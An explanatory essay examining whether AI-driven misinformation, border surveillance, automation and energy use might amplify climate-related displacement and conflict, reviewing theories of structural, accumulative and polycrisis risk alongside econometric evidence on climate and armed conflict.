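# How AI could interact with climate stress, migration and political instability

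## The question and the links it consists of

Writers on security policy and catastrophic risk ask whether the harms they expect from artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly false information, surveillance and lost jobs, could combine with drought, flood and forced migration to make societies less stable. Political scientists have studied climate and war for more than fifteen years, according to *Climate change as a driver of armed conflict* (2026), a brief by Nina von Uexkull and Halvard Buhaug for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Work on AI's role in such crises is newer, and much of it consists of scenarios.

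### The claim at full strength

The claim has two halves that developed separately, and the climate half is older. CNA (2007), a non-profit research organisation in Virginia, published the findings of a panel of retired American officers who expected harvests to fail, disease to spread and water to become scarce in countries that were already fragile. Large populations would move in search of resources. Weak governments would lose control, and internal conflict, extremism and authoritarian rule would follow. The officers also expected drought in Latin America and Africa to increase pressure on the United States and Europe to take people in.

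On the AI half of the question, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) suggests that unemployment can drive people towards extremism, that distrust of institutions and false information go together, and that surveillance gives governments an authoritarian answer to unrest. The report adds, "Once established, these loops could become self-reinforcing." *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) connects the two halves in two ways. Social media algorithms that promote misleading material make it harder for a public to agree on climate policy, and the computing behind AI uses energy and so adds emissions.

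In the strong version of the argument, drought and flood destroy livelihoods and drive people out, the places that receive them turn hostile, and governments weaken or begin to fight. AI is said to worsen every step. It supplies convincing lies about who is to blame, makes borders harder and more dangerous to cross, and takes away jobs that might have supported a family, while the power stations that supply its data centres add to the warming that started the process. Writers differ on how bad the outcome would be. Some describe riots and bad government, while *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes small harms that gradually weaken a society until a modest shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

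Much of this literature is deliberately focused on harm. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales sets AI's benefits aside and compares the exercise to NASA's study of how a mission could fail. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also say little about the benefits. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but it cannot show how large the net harm would be. Palinkas, Özbilgin and colleagues suggest that AI tools may help aid workers and officials understand climate migration and act earlier to reduce the harm.

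### The links

Nobody can test a claim this long all at once, so it has to be divided into links, each a single cause-and-effect step. A cascade is a sequence in which harm in one system causes harm in the next.

| Link | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Climate stress to armed conflict | Lost income, scarce water or dear food makes organised violence likelier, or makes existing violence worse |
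| Climate stress to displacement | Heat, drought, floods, storms or a rising sea force out people who would otherwise have stayed |
| Arrivals to political reaction | Newcomers change how residents vote, protest or behave towards them |
| AI through false content | Misleading text, images, audio or video made with AI turns fear or blame on a group, whether or not the maker meant to mislead |
| AI through border surveillance | Sensors and software that detect, identify, predict or score people on the move, with little human input, change who crosses, where, and at what danger |
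| AI through job loss | Automation removes income that families under climate stress would have lived on |
| AI through its energy use | Emissions from computing add noticeably to climate stress |

Climate stress can contribute to instability by several routes. *Climate Security* (Busby, 2023) observes that research on climate and security follows the effects of warming into instability through agriculture, migration and disasters. A drought can therefore contribute to violence in a district that nobody has left. Because there are several routes, a weak link undermines only the versions of the claim that depend on it. The popular version, in which climate refugees destabilise the countries they reach, depends on several weak links.

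### An invented household

No such family as the following exists. The example only shows where each link enters.

A couple grow millet on four hectares in a dry district, where they live with their three children and the husband's mother. The rains have been poor for most of a decade, and then one year they fail outright. The family sells its goats, but the neighbours are selling theirs too, so prices are low. Herders from further north bring their cattle down early to the one well that still has water. Two men die in a fight over the well. This is at least the beginning of the link from climate stress to armed conflict.

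Displacement begins when the couple decide to leave for the provincial capital. They have money for five bus fares and would need a sixth for the grandmother, who says she was never going anyway. Researchers call her position immobility, which means staying in a dangerous place either by choice or for lack of the money or the right to leave. It is hard to tell which is true of her.

The eldest daughter finds work in the city translating customer complaints for a foreign firm. Within a year the firm gives the work to an AI system. Her wage had covered the rent, and without it the father and the elder son set off for the border. Thermal cameras on a tower along the usual road detect people walking at night, and software alerts a patrol, so the two pay a guide to take them on a longer route through the hills.

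The migrants arrive in a town where rents have risen and the clinic is full. A week later, an AI-generated video circulates that shows foreign men setting fire to the grain store, which is still standing. A crowd breaks the windows of the migrants' hostel, and in the spring the town elects a council that has promised to close the hostel. The false content and the reaction to arrivals affect the same people in the same week, and it would be difficult to say how much of the vote came from the video and how much from the rents.

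The computers behind the translation system, the cameras and the video used electricity, some of it generated from gas, which added to the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Nobody could trace a later drought in the millet district to these computers' emissions.

Stories like this are more persuasive than they should be, because each added detail makes them more vivid but less probable. If each of five steps followed from the one before it half the time, the family would reach the hostile town in about three cases out of a hundred. With good rain the following year, for example, the story might have ended at the bus station. The border crossing is especially unusual, since most movement connected with climate and disasters is temporary and stays inside one country, as Lawrence Huang explains in the Migration Policy Institute's *Climate Migration 101*.

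### How widely people use AI

The kinds of AI in the example are all familiar by late 2026. The World Economic Forum reports that fabricated videos and images have circulated in recent elections in the United States, Ireland, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Japan, India and Argentina. Both sides in Ukraine use AI in intelligence work and autonomous systems. A 2022 review by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen found that states of every kind, from closed autocracies to advanced democracies, had already adopted AI surveillance. Ordinary use is much more uneven. The Forum's figures from January 2026 put adoption at 27% of the working-age population in North America and 9% in sub-Saharan Africa, though use has probably grown since. A family in a poor farming district may therefore first encounter AI when someone else uses it, such as a foreign employer or a border guard.

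### Stress, displacement, instability

Climate stress is lasting or repeated pressure on livelihoods from heat, drought, floods, storms or sea-level rise. A climate shock is a single extreme event, such as one flood or one drought year. The invented family had lived with stress for a decade before the shock of the failed rains. In the Joint Research Centre brief, von Uexkull and Buhaug similarly distinguish between long-term change in average conditions and short-term departures from the average. They point out that most research on conflict has measured the short-term departures. That research therefore provides less evidence about slow change, such as a coast that floods a little more each year.

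Displacement is forced movement from home, either within a country or across a border. Crossing a border changes a person's legal position, but the 1951 Refugee Convention does not recognise climate change as grounds for protection, and international law has no category of "climate refugee", so the father and son in the example could not claim asylum because of the drought. Statistics on displacement count either movements ("displacements") or people ("displaced people"), and newspapers often mix up the two. A family of five that flees two floods in a year adds ten to the first total and five to the second.

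Political instability ranges from protest and riot, through the breakdown of government, to armed conflict. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that tracks wars, defines armed conflict as organised political violence with at least 25 battle-related deaths in a year. Protests can also have large consequences. The World Economic Forum credits them with political change in Sri Lanka in 2022, Bangladesh in 2024 and Nepal in 2025. But a finding about one part of this range does not carry over to another. A study of armed conflict would correctly exclude both the fight at the well, which killed two men, and the crowd at the hostel, which killed no one. A study of riots might include only the hostel incident.

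### "Threat multiplier"

The term most often used to link climate to instability, "threat multiplier", comes from military planning. A CNA panel introduced it in April 2007. The panel consisted of eleven retired admirals and generals, according to the press release carried by Resilience, *Climate change poses serious threat to U.S. national security* (2007). Sherri Goodman, who directed the panel's work, later co-wrote a history of the term. That history, *Climate Change as a “Threat Multiplier”* (Goodman and Baudu, 2023), explains that climate change interacts with existing threats and can make them worse.

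The officers offered this as a reason to prepare, not as a finding about causes. In their opening letter they proposed "moving beyond the arguments of cause and effect" to start planning, and their chairman, General Gordon Sullivan, argued that a commander who waits for complete certainty will meet disaster on the battlefield before getting it. This is reasonable for someone planning 30 to 40 years ahead. But the phrase entered public debate when research on climate and conflict had barely begun, and people have since quoted it as though it were a research finding.

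The language then became stronger. According to Scott's *Promise and Peril*, the Pentagon's main policy review adopted "threat multiplier" in 2014, linking climate change to terrorism and other violence. The same year, CNA's board moved on to "catalyst for conflict", which Mogelgaard (2014), in *Military Leaders See Population Growth, Natural Resources as Key Factors*, interprets as a more direct and immediate risk. The older phrase now appears in writing on AI. In *AI’s Environmental Footprint Is a Gendered Security Risk*, Bah (2026) calls climate change a threat multiplier and says its collision with AI infrastructure is "certain" to have immediate and long-term effects, a much stronger claim than the officers made about climate change alone.

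Joshua Busby, a political scientist at the University of Texas, makes a more practical objection in Climate Diplomacy's *It's time we think beyond "threat multiplier" to address climate and security*. He says the phrase doesn't identify which combinations of conditions are dangerous, and so gives no guidance on what to do. He and von Uexkull looked for countries with a recent history of conflict, a large share of workers in farming and groups shut out of government, and added data on water shortage. Based on their conflict history and dependence on farming, twenty countries were perennially at risk, many of them in the Sahel. Eleven of the twenty had severe water deficits in late 2018 and early 2019. Busby calls the measure crude, but unlike the phrase "threat multiplier", it can be checked against later events.

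### Coinciding, causing, amplifying

Statements about climate, AI and unrest can mean three different things. The first is that the pressures occur together, and the second is that one causes another. The third and strongest claim is amplification, which means that two pressures together do more harm than the sum of what each does alone.

Evidence that these problems occur together is easy to find. In the World Economic Forum's survey of the gravest risks over the next two years, false information, extreme weather, armed conflict and involuntary migration all rank in the top ten. The ranking shows which risks respondents worry about at the same time, but not whether one contributes to another. The Straits Times' *90 million displaced people at risk from climate threats* (2026) reports the UN refugee agency's figure of nearly 90 million displaced people in countries facing drought, floods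 and extreme heat. That figure also describes an overlap, because it includes displaced people in those countries regardless of what drove them from home.

To show that a drought caused violence, researchers must show that there would have been less violence without it. Syria is the usual test case. A record drought struck before 2011, many farming families moved to the cities, and protests broke out that turned into civil war. Von Uexkull and Buhaug find little evidence that drought and displacement were important to the protests, which centred on political demands. They attribute the war to the state's ruthless response and the arming of its opponents. Scholars at a January 2026 roundtable gave the drought a larger role. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' summary, *Climate Change and Global Conflict* (2026), the drought worsened existing unrest, although the participants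 blamed the water shortage largely on farm policy. Neither group disputes that the drought and the uprising coincided.

Some writers say that climate stress amplifies violence but avoid saying that it causes it. The Center for Climate & Security (2011) denied that its analysis implied any "direct, or exclusive, causality" and spoke only of correlation and multiplication. It can consistently deny that drought is the sole cause of violence, but not that drought is a cause at all, since a drought that multiplies violence is one of the causes of the extra violence. Such loose wording is common. IUNS's *Navigating New Horizons*, a summary of a UN foresight report, describes the crises in a "polycrisis" (several crises so entangled that their joint harm exceeds the sum of their separate harms) as "amplifying, accelerating and synchronizing". Each of these three verbs would need different evidence.

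The invented border town can illustrate amplification. Suppose a crowded year, with high rents and many arrivals, brings two more attacks on newcomers than usual, and a false video in an otherwise quiet year brings one more. If the crowding and the video together bring three more attacks, their effects have only added up, but if they bring ten more, each has made the other worse. To tell the difference, a researcher needs to compare towns that had only the video, only the crowding, both, or neither, and such comparisons are hard to find. Bales's scenario relies on this kind of interaction, but among the harms of AI itself, and it leaves out AI's effect on the climate. The claim that a drought and a false video amplify each other needs separate evidence.

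## How theories of AI risk explain gradual, combined harm

Anyone who claims that AI amplifies climate stress needs to explain why separate harms would combine. Researchers who study AI risk have offered several explanations since 2019. Most of them were responding to a tendency in their own field to imagine disaster as one event caused by one actor, and few were thinking about drought or migration.

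### Structural risk

Analysts used to sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the use of a system to do harm, such as automating fraudulent messages. An accident occurs when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which is harm that comes from the way a technology changes its surroundings and the choices people face. It can occur even when the technology works as intended and nobody misuses it.

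Their main illustration is the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped cause it. The timetables interlocked, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and even those that mainly wanted to defend themselves had little time to wait. Historians still dispute how much this mattered, but if that reading is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as intended.

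A risk is structural if the danger would have stayed about the same even if a single person had behaved better. A harm that a more careful engineer would have prevented is an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. By this test, the daughter in the invented millet family suffered a structural harm when she lost her translation job. The software worked properly, her employer broke no rule, and a kinder manager might only have delayed the decision until a competitor forced it.

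Structures also affect AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its rivals, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident with structural causes, and many other cases combine the two. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone helped to write, warns that a category based on how important the structural causes are would have "vague boundaries". The idea of structural risk is most useful as a reminder of where to look for causes, and it does not provide an estimate of how much harm to expect.

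### AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connected ordinary AI to catastrophe using the term "risk factor", which they took from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor may not be a catastrophe itself, but it makes one more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity could survive such a war, but it might push governments to build or use nuclear or biological weapons.

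Some of the causal paths in these theories involve power. If states race each other to develop AI, they may neglect other dangers and cut corners on safety, and at worst the tension could end in a nuclear first strike. Technology companies can become strong enough to resist regulation. For example, when Australia proposed in February 2021 that online platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Surveillance gives states more power over their citizens and could help a repressive government last.

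In other paths to gradual harm, AI affects the information people receive. Recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees, favour emotional and often angry material because it keeps people on the site. This makes the public more polarised and elected politicians less willing to compromise, so a parliament may fail to pass laws against a serious danger. On this account, AI makes people less able to prevent a catastrophe but does not cause it.

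Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew all these paths as a graph. In it, tension between states affects five of their six sources of existential risk, while surveillance of citizens affects only one. They rightly call conclusions from such a comparison "speculative at best", because the graph doesn't show how strong each effect is, and one strong effect could easily matter more than five weak ones. The low count for surveillance is therefore a poor reason to dismiss border surveillance, which the graph leaves out.

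### Accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has developed the fullest theory of gradual harm. She contrasts it with what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which an existential catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent machine. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over every resource it can find, because almost any resource helps it make more paperclips.

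In her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The two hypotheses differ in causal structure as well as speed. The paperclip machine is a single, unchecked cause that affects everything. In the accumulative case, many unremarkable AI systems each disrupt one part of society, and these disruptions reinforce each other. Partial recoveries can interrupt the decline.

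Kasirzadeh takes her account of how this happens from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another. It has four stages:

1. Perturbation: a small disturbance starts the process, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. Propagation: the disturbance travels along existing connections. A small trading error, for instance, can set off automated responses across a market.
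3. Cascade: the effects grow as they spread. One AI system may build on another's mistake and enlarge it, or the disturbance may return to where it began and go round again.
4. Transition: beyond some threshold, a small push changes the whole system abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

Her political example of a loop is surveillance. A government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

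To show the whole process, she imagines a world in 2040 that she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". Each letter of MISTER stands for a harm that AI has by then been causing for years.

| Letter | Harm | What has happened by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| M | Manipulation | AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it to the response, and rational public debate is nearly impossible |
| I | Insecurity threats | Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories engineer pathogens, and people cannot trust messages that seem to come from friends |
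| S | Surveillance | Democracies and autocracies alike watch their populations |
| T | Erosion of trust | People behave as though someone is always watching, and faith in institutions declines |
| E | Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc |
| R | Rights infringement | Software singles people out unfairly, and many censor themselves |

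In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. After years of false content, they distrust one another, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in healthcare and communications also begin to fail. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The trigger in this story does not fit the theory very well. Kasirzadeh holds that a modest disturbance could bring down an already fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. The story shows earlier damage making an enormous shock worse, but not how an ordinary shock, such as one bad drought, could have the same result.

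### Polycrisis

"Polycrisis" was the buzzword of the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023. Researchers at the Cascade Institute in Canada have since tried to define it precisely. They use it to mean "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that significantly worsens humanity's prospects, which excludes crises that merely happen at the same time (Mark, Holder and colleagues, *Understanding polycrisis*, 2025).

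In the Cascade Institute's model, a crisis requires both a slow stress and a fast trigger. Mark and colleagues use the example of a bridge, where corrosion of the supports is a stress and a sudden burst of extreme wind is a trigger. A corroded bridge might stand for years in calm weather, then collapse in a wind that a sound bridge would survive. Similarly, a decade of poor rain can leave a farming district so weak that one failed harvest ruins it.

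Crises in different systems can connect in several ways. They may share a stress, as when an ageing population strains both hospitals and public finances. One crisis may cause another, as when the COVID-19 pandemic led governments to spend heavily, which contributed to inflation. Or crises may worsen each other in a feedback loop, which can continue until something interrupts it. For example, economic turmoil helps nationalist leaders win power, they withdraw from international cooperation, and the economy deteriorates further, for which they blame foreigners.

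Mark and colleagues accept most of this model but disagree about when a crisis begins. The Cascade Institute says it begins when a system leaves its stable state and people suffer. Mark and colleagues doubt that societies, which are always changing, have a stable state to leave. They define a crisis as a period of high and rising risk in which someone has to make urgent decisions, so the Cuban Missile Crisis counts even though it did not lead to nuclear war. By this definition, a district can be in a drought crisis as soon as forecasters expect the rains to fail, while officials still have time to send food or money.

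### Systemic risk in 2025 and 2026

Grey and Segerie (2025) later placed these ideas in a broader classification in their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They distinguish misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not want) and systemic risk, meaning unintended threats that emerge as AI spreads through society. They divide systemic risk into decisive and accumulative kinds, as Kasirzadeh does. Their accumulative harms include mass unemployment and "epistemic erosion", the growing difficulty of telling truth from fiction. They admit that many real risks do not fit neatly into any one category.

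Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, argues that AI catastrophes are usually described too vaguely, and sets out step by step how six of them might happen. Chin covers accumulative risk under the name "gradual loss of control". In Chin's example, capable AI spreads through the economy and displaces workers, who can no longer afford what they need to survive and lose control over their lives. Chin also separates first-order effects, such as unemployment, from second-order effects, such as the political instability that may follow. Researchers give less attention to second-order effects, although these matter more for unrest. Chin does not estimate how likely any of the pathways is.

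Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, connects AI directly to polycrisis, arguing that developers test a system on its task and miss its effects on everything around it. In one of her examples, drones that reduce pesticide use look successful when researchers measure the chemicals on a field. But most smallholders cannot get the drones, which may therefore speed up the replacement of small farms by large ones. She also cites evidence on self-driving vehicles. Better fuel economy cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average, yet a self-driving electric car may cause about 8% more emissions over its whole life than an ordinary electric one, partly because people travel more when travel is easier.

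From such cases, Pérez-Ortiz argues that AI systems whose designers ignore systemic consequences are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. She describes this claim as falsifiable, which is more than most of the literature offers. To test it, however, researchers would have to agree on how to measure instability, and she finds the concept of systemic risk underdeveloped in AI governance.

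### Climate and migration in these theories

Most of these writers say little about climate and almost nothing about migration. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention climate change in passing, as an example of a bad outcome that can happen without anyone intending it. Kasirzadeh uses it mainly as an analogy, because each greenhouse gas emission seems minor but together they change the climate. She lists AI's energy consumption among its social risks, but MISTER does not include environmental damage. Her hypothesis does allow external events to further strain a weakened society, and a drought could be one of them, but she does not develop the idea.

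Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss climate change at more length, but they put it at the end of the causal path. In their account, AI makes a climate catastrophe more likely by confusing the public, using energy and helping companies find oil and gas. In the cascade from drought to unrest, climate stress comes first. Their graph doesn't include the circle that could join the two accounts, in which AI worsens the climate and the climate worsens the instability that AI also adds to. Chin gives environmental and geopolitical risk separate pathways, and the environmental one stops at environmental damage without extending to displacement.

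Researchers at the Cascade Institute describe a vicious circle in which nationalist governments cooperate less and fail to slow climate change. Extreme weather then sends migrants towards richer countries, where their arrival strengthens nationalism and leads to attacks on refugees. Disasters may also contribute to civil wars, which displace more people. The researchers stress that none of this is inevitable. AI is marginal to their account, where it appears as an upheaval in the world's information system with unclear effects on jobs and security.

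The journey to richer countries is the doubtful step. Most people displaced by climate and disasters stay in their own country, so the loop would begin with a fairly small share of those who move. A small number of arrivals could still cause a large political reaction, but that claim needs its own evidence. The researchers with the most to say about migration have little to say about AI, and vice versa. The full cascade, in which AI worsens every step from drought to unrest, combines parts of theories developed for other purposes.

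### Objections and replies

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on critical thresholds, but she does not say where they lie. She says that working them out is "beyond the scope" of her paper, although she suggests that historical precedents, expert judgement and regular monitoring could help. Until someone locates the thresholds, the hypothesis fits every outcome, because the only way to tell whether a society had reached one is to see whether it collapsed. The Cascade Institute's researchers have a similar problem, since they deliberately leave open how much harm makes a polycrisis.

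She does answer a related objection, that the cumulative effects of so many small disruptions are too complex to predict. She accepts that they are complex but argues that a theory that acknowledges this can guide regulators. They could monitor how harms combine across sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system, and researchers could refine the theory with computer simulations. This is a reasonable research plan, but regulators would still need to know which measurements indicate danger.

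Another objection is that a scenario such as MISTER is not evidence, because its events could follow one another without contradiction and still be unlikely. Its figure of nearly 40% of jobs lost is part of the story, not a forecast. Kasirzadeh presents the scenario as an illustration and concludes only that there is "no inherent reason" to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. This comparison establishes little, because much of the case for the decisive hypothesis also rests on thought experiments such as the paperclip machine.

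Accumulation has one advantage over a simple chain of events as an explanation, because it doesn't require every step to happen. Many different combinations of harm could weaken a society, and each additional route makes that outcome somewhat more likely. How much more likely depends on how often the harms occur and whether they last. No scenario can answer those questions about the individual links.

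These theories are probably weakest in their treatment of recovery. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without permanently ruining humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can travel fast, but poor evidence that societies cannot recover, since most economies did recover and the same connections helped distribute vaccines. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that an irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely improbable.

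Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss of control, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, raises the same difficulty. Trading algorithms reacted to one large sale and to each other, and American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value. Although firms had adopted automated trading over years, the crash happened within minutes and prices rebounded within half an hour.

Mark and colleagues are more pessimistic. They rate recovery as highly probable after a local cascading disaster, such as Japan's earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident in 2011, but as improbable or impossible in a polycrisis. Their main reason is that much of the damage to the climate and ecosystems is irreversible. That is a good reason to expect lasting climate stress, but it does not follow that societies will fail, because people can adapt to a permanently changed climate.

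Puerto Rico is better evidence for the idea that harms accumulate. Hurricane Irma damaged the island's power grid in 2017, and relief workers sent emergency supplies on to neighbouring islands that were worse off. Two weeks later Hurricane Maria struck, and more than 4,000 people died. A drought in 2019 and earthquakes in early 2020 then hit infrastructure that was already fragile. One shock left people less able to withstand the next. However, the account does not involve AI, and damage to one island cannot show that a whole civilisation would collapse.

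Kasirzadeh also allows a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not necessarily permanent. This version is easier to defend, and it is enough for studying political instability, because a riot or the fall of a government can do great harm even if the country recovers within a few years.

Critics suspect that "polycrisis" is a new label for ordinary history. Some argue that people see connections between events that are only weakly related. Others point out that a crisis often leads to cooperation and invention, and that a response to one problem can ease another, which they call a "polysolution". The Cascade Institute's researchers concede that the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008–09 were earlier polycrises, but they think the damage to the Earth's natural systems and the density of the world's connections are new. They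 note that the value of world merchandise trade grew twelvefold between 1980 and 2022. Mark and colleagues similarly call the elements of a polycrisis "very familiar" but argue that disasters will now come more often and leave less time to recover.

The trade figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it is in current prices, so part of the growth is inflation. More trade also does not always mean more fragility, since shipping can spread a shortage between continents but can also bring grain to a district where the harvest has failed.

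## Does climate stress cause armed conflict?

The world had 61 civil and interstate conflicts in 2024, the highest number on record, according to the Joint Research Centre brief. It was also the first year in which the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above its late-nineteenth-century level. The two upward trends are weak evidence that warming causes conflict, because many other things rose over the same decades. Researchers have therefore looked for comparisons in which the weather differs but other conditions are as similar as possible.

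### Comparing a place with itself

Comparing hot countries with cool ones cannot show whether climate causes conflict. *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2014) explains why, using Nigeria and South Africa as an example. The two countries differ in climate and in their rates of civil conflict, but they also differ in history, culture and much else that nobody has measured. Statistical adjustments for income or type of government cannot remove all those differences.

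Most recent studies instead compare a place with itself in hotter and cooler years. A district has nearly the same people, borders and history in one year as in the next, so if the hotter year is also the more violent one, heat is a plausible reason. A single pair of years could be a coincidence, so researchers pool many places over decades. The basic equation is:

conflict(i, t) = β × climate(i, t) + μ(i) + θ(t) + ε(i, t)

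Here i is the place and t is the year. The term μ covers permanent differences between places, such as terrain, and θ covers anything that affected all places in the same year, such as a global recession. The term ε is whatever remains unexplained. Researchers want to estimate β, which measures how much conflict changes when the weather departs from what is normal for that place.

They usually report β per standard deviation, a measure of how much a place's weather typically varies. Roughly one year in six is at least one standard deviation warmer than average.

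A hot year might only bring forward a fight that would have broken out the next year anyway, so that violence rises and then falls by the same amount. To account for this, Burke and his co-authors add together the effects of this year's weather and last year's. The sum also includes delayed effects, such as when poor rain late in one year ruins a harvest in the next.

The design is much less suited to slow warming. To measure the effect of a change that takes a century, researchers would have to compare a place with itself a hundred years earlier, when its population, economy and government were too different for a fair comparison. The three economists call this the method's central drawback. Using hot years as a stand-in for a hotter climate assumes that people respond to both in the same way. *Does climate change cause conflict*, an article from the International Growth Centre, a research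 organisation, calls this assumption "a big leap". Farmers who expect permanent heat may plant other crops, which would reduce the effect on conflict, or a run of bad years may use up their savings and increase it.

In slides for a World Bank seminar, Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) report that the estimated effects of climate on conflict tend to grow when researchers use longer periods and allow for longer delays. They infer that people may not adapt automatically, even over a decade or so. Scientists expect warming to continue for much longer than that this century.

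### How large is the effect?

Estimates of how much climate affects conflict have shrunk as studies have accumulated. *Quantifying the influence of climate on human conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) found that group conflict rose by 14% for each standard deviation of warmer temperatures or more extreme rainfall. A year later, their review of 55 studies put the figure for temperature at 11.3%. The most recent version, *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (2024), written with Joel Ferguson, covers 80 studies and finds average effects that are smaller but still statistically clear. *Climate change and conflict*, a summary of that work by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, estimates that the average climate change expected by 2050 would increase group conflict by about 4.9% to 9.8% and violence between individuals by 3.8% to 7.6%.

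The range for group conflict corresponds to an increase of roughly 2.5% per standard deviation of warming, multiplied by the two to four standard deviations the economists expect by mid-century. But the World Bank slides give a median of about 5% per standard deviation across 47 studies of group conflict, which would imply an increase of 10% to 20%. The projection therefore depends a good deal on how one averages studies with different results.

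All these figures are relative increases. If a district has a 10% chance of group conflict in a given year, the 2050 projection would raise that chance to between 10.5% and 11%. People in the district might never notice the change, but across a continent it would mean many more deaths. "Group conflict" also includes riots, land invasions and coups, so it is much broader than armed conflict as the Uppsala programme defines it. The economists acknowledge that the projection leaves out new adaptation.

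Halvard Buhaug and others argued that the earlier estimates resulted from biased decisions about how to combine the studies. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel replied in *Reconciling Climate-Conflict Meta-Analyses* (2014) that this was false and that their critics had made statistical and coding errors. Burke and Buhaug later both co-wrote *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019), an assessment that tried to establish what the two sides agreed on.

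For that assessment, facilitators interviewed eleven leading experts for six to eight hours each and then brought them together for two days. The experts considered only organised armed conflict within countries. On average, they judged that climate had substantially increased the risk in about 5% of conflicts over the past century, with individual answers from 0% to 15%. They put the probability of a substantial increase in risk at 13% if the world warms by about 2°C, and at 26% for about 4°C. At 4°C, individual answers ranged from 10% to 50%. The estimates for future warming assume that societies remain as developed as they are today.

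The experts also ranked sixteen causes of conflict. They judged low economic development, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence to be especially influential. They ranked climate near the bottom and were more uncertain about its influence than about any other cause.

These percentages are careful opinions that the experts formed from the same disputed studies. Hendrix (2020), who co-wrote the assessment, later asked in the essay *Are We Radically Underestimating the Effects of Climate on Armed Conflict* whether the field was underestimating the danger. The experts judged that climate had relatively little effect on the four main causes. If climate has done more to keep countries poor than they supposed, some of the violence they attributed to poverty would be due to drought and heat, and the 5% could be too low.

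### El Niño and the outbreak of war

El Niño is a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that makes some regions drier and others wetter, and La Niña is its cool opposite. They provide a natural experiment because politics cannot cause either of them. Inside Climate News' *Climate Shifts Drove Wars in 90-Plus Nations Since 1950, Study Shows* reported that researchers in 2011 linked El Niño to 21% of conflicts in tropical states between 1950 and 2004. The question is topical because a "super El Niño" is under way in late 2026, according to Stockholm University's *El Niño triggered famine in Europe in the past* (2026).

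*Global and Regional Climate Modes Modulate Armed Conflict Risk* (Bagwell, Dee and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, May 2026) tested the link between climate and armed conflict in more detail. Many earlier studies recorded only the country where a conflict began, although one part of a large country may be dry while another floods. For the new study, two students read news reports in several languages to locate each outbreak, which could take an hour per conflict (Rice University, *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*). The dataset covers 555 conflicts from 1950 to 2023 (Table.Media, *Climate fluctuations*, 2026).

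The risk of conflict was higher during El Niño than during La Niña. The increase came mainly from regions that El Niño makes drier, and the researchers found no credible relationship in regions that it makes wetter. They also examined the Indian Ocean Dipole, a similar seesaw in sea temperatures further west. Both of its phases raised the risk where it affects the weather most, particularly in the Horn of Africa and parts of South-East Asia. Sylvia Dee, a climate scientist on the team, suggests that rapid swings between phases may disrupt already vulnerable regions.

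The threshold result comes from comparing regions by how closely their weather follows El Niño. Beyond some basic level of exposure, more exposed regions did not face a proportionally higher risk of conflict, and the evidence for a threshold depended on the size of the areas the researchers compared. The result may help to identify susceptible regions, but aid agencies cannot use it to determine how dry a season must be before fighting becomes likely. Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* therefore overstated the result when it reported that violence becomes more likely only once drought passes certain thresholds.

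The sample is also fairly small. It contains 555 outbreaks over 74 years, or seven or eight a year worldwide, and the researchers had to divide these by region and by phase. Frederi Viens, a statistician and co-author, says "We can't say definitively that climate causes conflict," though he thinks some climate patterns change its probability. Another co-author, Justin Mankin, stresses that social, political and economic conditions matter far more.

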